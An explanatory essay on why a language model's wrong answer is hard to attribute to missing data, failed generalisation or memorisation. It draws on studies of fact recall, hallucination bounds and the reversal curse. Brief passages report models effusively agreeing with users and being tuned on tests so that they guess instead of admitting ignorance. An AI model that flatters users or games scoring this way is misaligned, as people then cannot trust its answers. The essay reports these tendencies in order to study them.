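# Why it is hard to tell whether a language model's error comes from missing data, failed generalisation or memorisation

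## Sutskever's remark and the three explanations of an error

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text. When one makes a mistake, it is usually unclear what in that text, or what gap in it, led to the mistake. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, raised this problem on 25 November 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training, is very difficult to reason about because it is "so hard to understand the manner in which the model relies on" its data. He asked whether, whenever the model makes a mistake, it could be because something is by chance "not as supported by the pre-training data". He added that "support" was maybe a loose term, and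 that he didn't know if he could say anything more useful.

The conversation had started with a puzzle about coding. Sutskever said that models do very well on hard tests but can alternate between the same two bugs. A user points out a bug, and the model effusively agrees and writes a fix that contains a second bug. When the user points out the second bug, the model's next fix brings back the first, and this can go on indefinitely. Sutskever offered two possible explanations, both about reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers have the model attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. The first, which he called the more whimsical, is that reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded to do basic things. The second is that the choice of tasks may be the problem. Pre-training required no choice of data because developers used everything, but they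 have to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, and they inadvertently take inspiration from the tests on which they want the next model to do well. If models also generalise poorly, this could produce high scores alongside odd behaviour elsewhere.

Sutskever compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and contrasted that student with one who does nearly as well after 100. Patel then suggested that pre-training might not generalise especially well either, and might only seem to because the practice is already somewhere in the training text. Sutskever made the remark about support in his reply. He was asking a question, not describing an error he had traced, but the question is a good one, and answering it requires some idea of what training does with text.

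### What training does with text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which its example model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draws vary, the same question can get different answers, and a single wrong answer may be due mostly to chance.

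Training adjusts the probabilities. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the token that came next. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.82, if the text continues with "all", and −ln 0.08, about 2.53, if it continues with "that". The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which in a large model are billions of adjustable numbers. For each parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that number moved slightly. The training program shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of text.

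Pre-training consists of this, repeated over a huge corpus. Dolma, a public corpus that Jurafsky and Martin describe, contains three trillion tokens. By the end, every passage has influenced the same set of numbers, and there is no record of how each passage changed them. In post-training, developers turn the pre-trained model into an assistant by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and applying reinforcement learning. Any of these stages may therefore have contributed to an assistant's mistake.

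### One wrong answer, three explanations

In his question, Sutskever contrasts errors caused by too little data with errors caused by something else. The second group is worth dividing into failed generalisation and memorisation, which gives three possible explanations. Each is a counterfactual claim about what the model would have done if its training had differed in one specified way.

Missing data means that the training text contained too little relevant to the question, so adding relevant text and retraining would remove the error. Failed generalisation means that the training text contained enough to work out the answer but the model did not apply it to the question, whereas a better learner would have got the answer from the same text. Memorisation means that the output reproduces particular training text and would have been different if that text had been left out.

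Suppose a user asks a model where Ilse Korvath, an invented Austrian botanist, was born. The right answer is Graz, but the model answers "Vienna". A researcher with the training corpus and unlimited computing power could run four tests, and in the simple case the explanations predict different results.

| Test | Missing data | Failed generalisation | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the corpus | Next to nothing on where Korvath was born | Text that gives Graz, or from which Graz follows | A passage, probably copied many times, whose wording leads to "Vienna" |
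| Reword the question | Wrong in every wording, perhaps with a different city each time | Right in some wordings | "Vienna" when the question resembles the passage, less often otherwise |
| Add documents and retrain | Pages that give Graz remove the error | More pages like the old ones change little; pages worded like the question help | "Vienna" persists until the new pages outweigh the copies |
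| Remove documents and retrain | No particular document matters much | Removing the pages that give Graz leaves this wrong answer in place | Removing the passage removes "Vienna", though "Graz" need not replace it |

A search that finds nothing does not prove that the data was missing. A search for "Korvath" near "Graz" would miss a page that places her birth in "the Styrian capital", or one that mentions only that she came from the same town as her husband and leaves his birthplace to another page. Rewording the question is by far the easiest test to run. If some phrasing reliably brings out "Graz" without giving the answer away, the fact is in the parameters and the problem is that the model fails to recall it. If no phrasing works, the test shows little, because the training text may have lacked the fact or the model may have failed to store it in any usable form.

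The direct test of memorisation is to remove documents from the training data and retrain the model, but the result can mislead. If forty websites carry the same sentence about Vienna, deleting one copy will do nothing. One retrained model is also weak evidence, because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the text, and an answer that the model gave with little confidence could change between two runs on identical data.

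### Why the explanations overlap

Adding documents is not a reliable test for missing data, because enough extra text can repair almost any failure of generalisation. Suppose the corpus contains "Graz is the birthplace of Ilse Korvath", but the model cannot use this to answer a user who asks where Korvath was born. A developer can fix the error by adding pages that put the fact the other way round. The error then counts as missing data, because the corpus lacked those pages, and also as failed generalisation, because the original text already held enough to answer the question.

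Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) measured this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They built arithmetic word problems with a generator that separates the calculation from the story, so that the same calculation can be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They then pre-trained small models, of 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens. The models saw problems with 2 to 20 operations in one story setting, A, but only problems with two operations in another, B. The researchers varied the amount of B data between models. Every model then got the same reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems, half in each setting. A model was counted as solving a problem in B if at least one of its 128 attempts had both the reasoning and the answer right.

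The skill did not transfer to B when B text made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, but it did at 1%, even on problems with 20 operations.

The model that saw 0.1% lacked data, since ten times as much text would have fixed it. But one could equally say that it failed to generalise, since the arithmetic was the same in both settings and the model had practised all of it in A. The experiment does show that researchers can measure how much data is enough for a given learner and a given kind of text. The figure comes from one small model, synthetic problems and one course of reinforcement learning, so it cannot be assumed to hold for birthplaces or for a model thousands of times larger.

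Whether data counts as "missing" therefore depends on how much text should have been enough, and for what learner. Sutskever used a person as the standard. He told Patel that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the pre-training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and would not make the mistakes that models make. By that standard, a great many errors on well-covered subjects count as failed generalisation, though the same errors would count as gaps in the data if the standard were a weaker learner.

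There are facts that no learner could infer, and for these the idea of missing data is at its cleanest. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse birthdays, which follow no pattern: knowing a million of them tells one nothing about the next. They treat each such fact as random and independent of the rest, and prove a lower bound on the error rate of a pre-trained model:

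error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them whose fact appears exactly once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the true frequencies, which pre-training tends to keep small. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. With a hundred million examples the two middle terms come to about two percentage points, so if a fifth of the examples are one-offs, a model with well-matched probabilities should get at least about 18% of such questions wrong. The bound uses one-offs to estimate how often a question will concern a fact absent from the training data. This method goes back to Alan Turing, who found that the share of a sample that has appeared only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something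 new.

Birthplaces are less arbitrary than birthdays, because a person's surname, language and career all give hints about where they were born. This makes the Korvath case harder to interpret. If most Austrian scientists in the corpus came from Vienna, sensible generalisation from little data would produce "Vienna". A search would also find plenty of text linking Austrian botanists to Vienna, which a researcher could easily mistake for a memorised source.

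Memorisation is not the opposite of learning either. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of models that write computer code, notes that researchers define memorisation in several ways, and that one prominent definition is word-for-word reproduction. It also cites work suggesting that memorisation may be a prerequisite for good generalisation. Under the counterfactual definition, a model that answers "Graz" because of one page in an obscure archive has memorised that page, which is what its users would want. Memorisation explains an error only when the model reproduces the wrong text, or the right text in the wrong place. It can also occur alongside missing data. A model whose training data contains nothing about Korvath may repeat a much-copied sentence about another botanist.

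Making Sutskever's loose term precise might avoid these tangles. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, defines a kind of support as the chance that a feasible number of samples from the model will include a complete correct solution. Qu uses this operational definition because sampling cannot distinguish a solution of probability zero from one of very small probability. For example, if a solution has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing on each attempt, a thousand attempts will miss it 99% of the time.

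Qu also measures whether a model can carry out each step of a solution in isolation. In the Korvath case, the steps would be knowing that Korvath and her husband came from the same town and that he came from Graz. A model that knows both facts and still answers "Vienna" has failed to combine them, and more text about either fact may not help. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions that executed every step reliably still did not improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A failed test of a step is weaker evidence, since the problem may have been divided wrongly or the question put in the wrong context.

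This is useful, but it differs slightly from Sutskever's question, which was about how an answer relates to the training text. Qu's support is a property of the trained model, as is the related theoretical quantity in *The Coverage Principle* (2025), the probability that a pre-trained model assigns to good responses. One can measure both without looking at any training documents. Low support therefore shows that the model got too little out of pre-training, but not whether the cause was the text or the learning.

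### Causes outside the three

Some errors fit none of the explanations well, for example when the corpus contains false statements. If an encyclopedia wrongly gives Korvath's birthplace as Vienna and a hundred sites repeat it, a model that answers "Vienna" has learned what was in its training text. Deleting all those pages would change the answer, so the error meets the test for memorisation, but a good learner would have made the same mistake.

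Interference can look similar. Training on thousands of pages about another Korvath, such as a Viennese composer, changes many of the same parameters and may cause the model to get wrong a fact it had earlier got right. Removing those pages would restore "Graz", although none of them contains anything about the botanist.

A model may also lack the capacity to represent the answer, whatever its data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of older programs that predicted each word from the previous two. The right continuation of "She lost it and was completely out of" is "her mind", but if the sentence starts with "He", it is "his mind". Such a program uses only the words "out of" in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

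Tokenisation, the cutting of text into tokens, can also cause errors. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3. Kalai and colleagues point out that models receive the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company trained to write out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and gets the correct answer, 1. If the two models had similar training data, which is plausible but unconfirmed, a gap in that data is not the main cause of the error.

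Post-training, where Sutskever looked first, is another possible cause. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such tests, a guess with any chance of being right is a better strategy than admitting ignorance, so developers who tune models to do well on them will tend to get models that guess. This may partly explain the Korvath error even if the data was missing. Missing data would explain why the model did not answer "Graz", but not why it answered "Vienna" instead of "I don't know".

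### Who can see the training data

Three of the four tests in the table require the training corpus, which nobody outside the company has for the leading models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, which readers would want to know before attributing a good score to generalisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, accepts that companies sometimes need to protect trade secrets and intellectual property, but warns that the secrecy makes models harder for outsiders to study.

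Publishing a model's parameters, as many developers do, does not solve this. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 releases. Of these, 27 had open weights (downloadable parameters) but limited access to the materials behind them, and none of the 27 disclosed enough for outsiders to replicate the training data. The other 14, classed as open source, all did. They include the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models and the Marin family. This difference is partly a matter of definition, since access to data helped determine how a release was classed. Disclosure has also not been improving on its own. Meta's report on its first Llama model named the data sources and the proportion drawn from each, but the later Llama reports in the audit contain no equivalent.

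An outsider can do little more with a closed model than reword the question. If the weights are open, the outsider can also add documents by training the model further on them. This only approximates the retraining that the definitions call for, because the new text comes at the end of training instead of being mixed in from the start. The developer, and anyone who works on a fully open model, can search the corpus or remove documents from it.

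Pre-training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and building such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even the developer won't spend that much to retrain the model for each document that might explain its error about Ilse Korvath. Researchers instead retrain small models or estimate a document's effect without retraining. One way to estimate it is with influence functions, which are formulas for how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less.

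## Facts that frontier models store but fail to recall

Someone who cannot see a model's training data can still question the model about text that the data almost certainly contained. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), at Google Research and the Technion in Israel, used Wikipedia for this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They investigated whether a model that answers wrongly never stored the fact (an empty shelf) or stored it but could not produce it when asked (a lost key). They call storing a fact in a model's parameters "encoding" and producing it on request "recall".

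Calderon and colleagues begin with the example of a question asking which well-known band made its debut at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester (the answer is Oasis). A model that gets this wrong may have nothing about the gig in its parameters, or it may be able to say where Oasis first played and fail only when given the club and asked for the band. A single question cannot distinguish these cases, so the researchers asked several questions about each fact and classified the fact by the pattern of answers.

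### The tests

Each fact in the WikiProfile benchmark links two things mentioned in the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia page. The one mentioned first is the subject, and the other is the object. A direct question gives the subject and asks for the object ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"). A reverse question gives the object and asks for the subject.

The encoding test gives the model the text that precedes a fact in its original passage. One of the facts comes from the page on the Glasgow band Love and Money. The model receives the paragraph up to the point where three former members of Friends Again form the group "along with bassist", and should continue with the name Bobby Paterson. Because an assistant might continue the paragraph in some other sensible way, a second version replaces the unfinished sentence with a question asking for the bassist's name. A model that passes either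 version counts as having encoded the fact.

The knowledge test omits the passage and consists of two direct and two reverse questions. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is phrased as a user might ask it. The model counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four.

The model answers every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as grader, compares each answer with the correct one. The grade for a question is

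*g* = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

and the model passes if *g* is above 0.5. Answers that are only partly right, or that do not address the question, are left out of the sum. Five right and three wrong is a pass (0.625), but four of each is a fail.

Models took the knowledge test twice, with and without thinking, meaning text that a model writes out before it answers. Some of the models had special training for this, and the researchers simply told the others to reason step by step. They ran the encoding test without thinking, since a model that reasons could work out the answer from other facts. The results sort each fact into one of five profiles:

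- Encoding failure: the model fails the encoding test and does not know the fact, even with thinking.
- Recall failure: it passes the encoding test but does not know the fact, even with thinking.
- Recall with thinking: it passes the encoding test and knows the fact only with thinking.
- Direct recall: it passes the encoding test and knows the fact without thinking.
- Inference without encoding: it fails the encoding test but knows the fact with thinking, perhaps by working it out.

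Every fact also has four multiple-choice questions, one for each question in the knowledge test, which brings the total to ten per fact.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also did most of the work of building the benchmark. It picked candidate facts from 10,000 Wikipedia pages, wrote the questions and used Google Search to look for rival answers. If any question about a fact was faulty, the fact was dropped. The researchers then checked by hand the 237 facts on which the four leading models had all failed at least one question. They removed 43 of these as badly made, which left 2,150 facts.

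### What the models stored and what they recalled

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and collected about 4.5 million answers. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for two leading models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5. It also covers the largest (27 billion parameters) and smallest (1 billion) versions of Gemma 3, Google's family of downloadable models.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
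|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26 to 34%, and with thinking they still failed to recall 11 to 12%. GPT-5 had encoded three quarters of the facts that it could not state correctly even with thinking.

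Increasing the size of Gemma models from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Some rise was inevitable, because a model has to store a fact before it can fail to recall it. Still, the larger model stored far more facts than it could reliably recall.

Recall failures were more common for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts in the most popular fifth, ranked by Wikipedia page views, and 94.5% of those in the least popular fifth. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. The other leading models showed the same pattern. In small models such as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, the gap in encoding between popular and rare facts was much wider.

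### How the scoring widens the gap

The encoding test is easier to pass because it requires only one success out of two questions, while the knowledge test requires four out of four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six questions, it would pass the encoding test for 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) but the knowledge test for only 66% (0.9⁴), even though all the questions were equally hard. These hypothetical results are close to GPT-5's actual ones. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the next, so the true effect must be smaller, though not zero.

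A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions, which ask for the same answer as the encoding test. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. By this measure it failed to recall about 17% of its stored facts, compared with about 35% under the full definition. The comparison is still slightly uneven, because the model had to pass both direct questions but only one version of the encoding test. Even so, 17% is a large share, and it is probably the most reliable figure in the study.

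The researchers repeated the analysis with several other thresholds, including 0.99, which in effect requires every graded answer to be right. The leading models still encoded nearly everything, and recall failures made up a larger share of the errors. The researchers also had a second grader, based on GPT-5, mark 4,160 of the answers, and it agreed with the first on 98.2% of them.

### Whether the passage gives the answer away

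A model might also pass the encoding test by guessing, since the passages have a median length of 100 words and give it a lot of help. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, or may only have picked up that her name sounds Swedish.

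Calderon and colleagues tried to screen out such cases. Their instructions for choosing facts ruled out, for instance, "South Africa" as the completion of a sentence that places an airline in Johannesburg. Three further checks removed almost two thirds of the candidates. The Love and Money passage looks safe because it names three other members of the band but gives no clue to Bobby Paterson. The smallest Gemma model was given the same passages and encoded only 14% of the facts, so the answers can't generally have been obvious from the text. But a stronger model is better at guessing, and the study has no control with passages too new to be in any of the models' training data, which would show how often a strong model guesses right.

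In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) later gave models a much smaller hint, only the first token of the right answer. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. But even one token carries information. The researchers point out that anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris.

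One experiment separated guessing from recall using questions for which the right first token was not among the model's own likely candidates. It paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a city, and gave the model each question followed by either its own correct first token or its partner's. The pairs were chosen so that the model had rated the two tokens about equally likely. A model that was only guessing should have continued "L" towards London as confidently as "P" towards Paris. The four models tested were more confident after the correct token in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the models had stored information they did not output, but the margin is modest and they may still have been guessing much of the time.

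In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a definition and asked for the word. When a model had failed 21 times in a row, they told it the first letter. In English, the model then found the right word in 62% of cases, compared with 11% when it tried again without the letter. The same procedure recovered just 2% on 300 items that were not about vocabulary.

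The design probably explains part of the conflict with Sok and colleagues. A first token is often longer than a letter, and their models had failed only once before getting the hint, so another attempt might have corrected some of the errors. Calderon and colleagues' rule has a similar weakness. A model that answers correctly three times in eight fails the question, though a user who asked again would have a fair chance of getting the right answer.

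### Wording and direction

Calderon and colleagues found that rewording the question, the easiest test for an outsider to run, made little difference. They ran 104 statistical tests comparing Wikipedia-like wording with natural wording, covering every model with and without thinking, and none showed a significant effect.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) seems to contradict this. It tested a Gemma and a Llama model on 30 equivalent wordings of each question. On the typical question that a model got right in some wordings but not others, Gemma was correct in only 17% of wordings and Llama in 13%. The two findings can both be true, because Calderon and colleagues tested whether one style of wording is harder overall, and the overall rate stays the same if rewording helps a model recall some facts but makes it fail on as many others. Trying many phrasings is still worthwhile for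 any single error.

All but one of the 13 models recalled a smaller share of the facts they had encoded when the question was reversed, a weakness researchers call the reversal curse. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% in reverse. The weakness disappeared in multiple choice, where nine models did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about as well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions and have trouble only in producing the answer. Calderon and Yona (2026) call the reversal curse "a recall problem" in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, their summary of the work.

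Multiple-choice results are weak support for such a firm claim, because the options include the answer. If "Oasis" is one of them, the model can use the fact in the direction it learned it, from Oasis to the Boardwalk, without needing a stored link from the club to the band. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) had already found that models can handle the reversed fact when both names appear in a multiple-choice question.

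The wording of some questions also rules out an option. For example, the reverse question about Love and Money asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again.

To measure how far this sort of inference can go, Xia and colleagues replaced the right option with a wrong one that fitted the definition fairly well, and models chose it in 28 to 41% of cases. When the researchers put the right word back, models chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the wrong one. So inference accounts for some of the success in multiple choice, though apparently not most of it. The same caution applies to *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), which reports that GPT-4o could almost never name who wrote papers with two citations or fewer, yet scored 79%, after correction for chance, when it had to pick the right team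 from four.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) looked inside models after extra training had cured the reversal curse, and reported that they behaved as if they had stored the fact twice, once for each direction. If ordinary models work the same way, a model that answers correctly when asked where Oasis first played, but not when asked who first played at the Boardwalk, lacks the second entry, which is an empty shelf in the paper's own metaphor.

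This affects the main result, because the encoding test checks only the direct direction. In the larger models, 40 to 50% of the failures were on reverse questions alone. The number of facts counted as stored but not recalled therefore depends a good deal on whether a fact and its reverse count as one fact to store or two.

### Why thinking helps

Models trained to think before answering could use thinking to recall 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not recall directly. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from nine points to two.

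These gains support the idea of lost keys if thinking gives a model access to something already stored. But thinking might also help by making the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. Calderon and colleagues reject this explanation for the models trained to think, because those models also became more consistent. They answered more questions correctly nearly every time, which variety alone cannot produce. The Gemma models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, became less consistent, so luck may well explain part of their gains.

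A model might also use thinking to derive the answer from other facts. For example, it could reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, so their first gig was probably there. The researchers argue against this explanation because thinking rescued only 5 to 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. For the best models, this evidence comes from very few cases. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode about 40 facts, and thinking rescued around six of them. The researchers also acknowledge that a model that hasn't stored a fact may lack the related facts needed to derive it.

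Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, offer better evidence. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The filler contains no facts or argument, so the model cannot have got the answer from a written derivation, although it may have used the extra computation to work something out internally.

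The model recalled more facts with real thinking than with filler. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as a list with thinking switched off. This restored most of the gain. Related facts seem to help the model recall the answer. They can also mislead it, as its final answer was more likely to be wrong when it had invented a fact while thinking.

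### What this leaves of the three explanations

WikiProfile's design nearly rules out missing data as a cause of errors, because its questions come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which developers are very likely to train on. This makes the study good for finding recall failures, but its 95 to 98% figure is weak evidence of how often missing data causes errors in general.

Less prominent facts may be quite different. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Li did not separate storage from recall, so some of those facts may be in the parameters too. Facts about an obscure botanist like Ilse Korvath are probably more like facts about Li's researchers than facts about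 Oasis.

The few encoding failures are ambiguous, because the text may have been absent from the training data or the model may have trained on it without retaining it. For example, one question concerns a fossil lent to a museum in December 2024, and the loan may be too recent to appear in some of the models' training data.

Failed generalisation is easiest to establish when the model can state the facts it needed, because no one then has to infer from a passage that those facts were stored. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two answers to questions about scientists. It also asked them separately for the fact that ruled out the wrong answer and the fact that fitted the right one. For one Claude model, 61% of the wrong choices were on questions where it stated both facts correctly.

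Calderon and colleagues' method mostly does not address memorisation, and they did not trace where the wrong answers came from. A model that names some other band for the Boardwalk may be guessing, or repeating a memorised sentence about a different gig. The encoding test is close to a test of memorisation, since a model can pass by reciting the rest of a familiar paragraph. It is reasonable to call a fact recited this way stored, but only in a limited sense if the model cannot produce it without the earlier part of the paragraph.

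Rare facts are the hardest to classify. Calderon and colleagues see the gap between rare and popular facts as a sign that models need to make better use of what they have stored, and they expect future gains to depend less on scaling. But the facts from popular pages, which the models recalled much better, probably also appear in more places elsewhere in the training text. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) found in *Predictable Confabulations* that recall of scholarly references improved with both model size and the amount of published work on the topic. They suggest that a model recalls a fact only when the fact's signal is strong enough to stand out from the interference of everything else the model has stored.

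If that is right, a model may store a rare fact too weakly to recall it without a hundred words of context, and training on more pages about the fact could make it recallable. The error would then count as missing data under the retraining definition, even though the model had stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues did not retrain any models, so their results cannot show whether extra text would have fixed the error.

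## Facts learned in one wording and missed in another

Calderon and colleagues had to assume that their models had trained on Wikipedia, but researchers who train a model on invented facts know every sentence in which each fact appears. They can also change those sentences and see whether an error goes away. In the best-known experiments of this kind, models learn a fact in one order and fail when a question reverses it.

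### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3 on facts about made-up celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers sorted the pairs into three groups of 30. The training text always put the name first for one group and the description first for another. Facts in the third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model had a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. With 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order used, this made 3,600 short documents. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these and then asked it, in new wordings, about the 60 facts that had appeared in only one order.

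When the training text put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model supplied the right name for 96.7% of questions that gave the description, but scored only 0.1% when given the name and asked for the description. When the name came first, it scored 50.0% in the trained order, partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly, and 0.0% in reverse. It showed no sign of partial learning in reverse either, since when given a description it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. The results were the same with other model sizes, other training settings and a dataset of 40,000 documents.

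Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When given the parent from those correct pairs, it named the child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI could check how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. The newer models in the WikiProfile study had a milder form of the same weakness, and research using influence functions has found that word order matters in pre-training too.

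### Why training works in one direction

Berglund and colleagues suggested that the training update causes this failure. Training on "A is B" changes how the model represents A, so that it predicts B from A. The loss for that sentence doesn't depend on predicting A from B, so the update need not change how the model represents B.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked this out for a very simple model, in which the score for token *y* coming after token *x* is

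score(*y* | *x*) = *x*ᵀΘ*y*

Here *x* and *y* are the vectors for the two tokens, and Θ is a table of numbers that training adjusts. Suppose each vector contains a single 1 and is otherwise zero. The score for B after A is then the entry in row A and column B of Θ, and the score for A after B is the entry in row B and column A. Training on "A B" raises the first entry and leaves the second unchanged. Zhu and colleagues proved that much the same happens with random vectors, if they are long enough. The training loss can become arbitrarily low while the loss on the reversed pair stays high, even when every other pair in the training set appears in both orders.

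Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, blame the task of predicting the next token. The probability of seeing A and B together can be written in two ways:

*p*(A) × *p*(B | A) = *p*(B) × *p*(A | B)

A perfect model of the text could predict A from B as well as B from A, but left-to-right training on sentences that start with A teaches a model only to predict B from A. One study compared this with training in which a model predicts randomly chosen parts of a text from the rest. On invented biographies, both methods taught models to give a person's birth date from the name. When asked for the name from the birth date, the left-to-right model scored 0% and the other scored 68%. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had reported a similar contrast on one reversal task, where GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% and Llama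 scored 0%.

The training objective cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary left-to-right models can learn to reverse facts under some conditions. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave each person and relation its own symbol instead of a name made of several tokens. After training on many other facts in both directions, standard models ranked the right answer at or near the top when tested on the reverse of facts that had appeared in only one direction. Wang and Sun conjecture that with ordinary names, a model represents a person differently when the name is in its input than when it is about to output the name, and fails to connect the two representations. Their results may differ from those of Zhu and colleagues because training also adjusted the vector for each symbol, whereas the vectors in Zhu and colleagues' simplest model were fixed.

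Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, partly corrected a model's failure to reverse learned facts by adding sentences that contain no information to its training data. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on facts about 100 invented couples. When trained only on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob", the model almost never answered that Bob's wife is Alice. They then added statements such as "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "the name of Bob is Bob", and repeated the original facts more often. Accuracy on the reversed questions rose to about 50%. Accuracy was close to 100% when the "names" were numbers one token long, but only 10% for names of three tokens.

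*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* may help explain this. In that study, models could learn to reverse facts when training hid parts of a sentence, but accuracy fell to zero if training never required them to predict A. Ma and colleagues' tautologies do require the model to predict Alice.

### Is a reversal failure a gap in the data?

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a strong case for failed generalisation. They put Berglund and colleagues' entire training set into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the model got nearly all the reversed questions right. When fine-tuned on the same documents instead, it got almost none right. The model had the same information both times and could carry out the inference, so the failure came from how fine-tuning had stored the facts. When the fine-tuned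 model was wrong, it always chose names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the description in the question.

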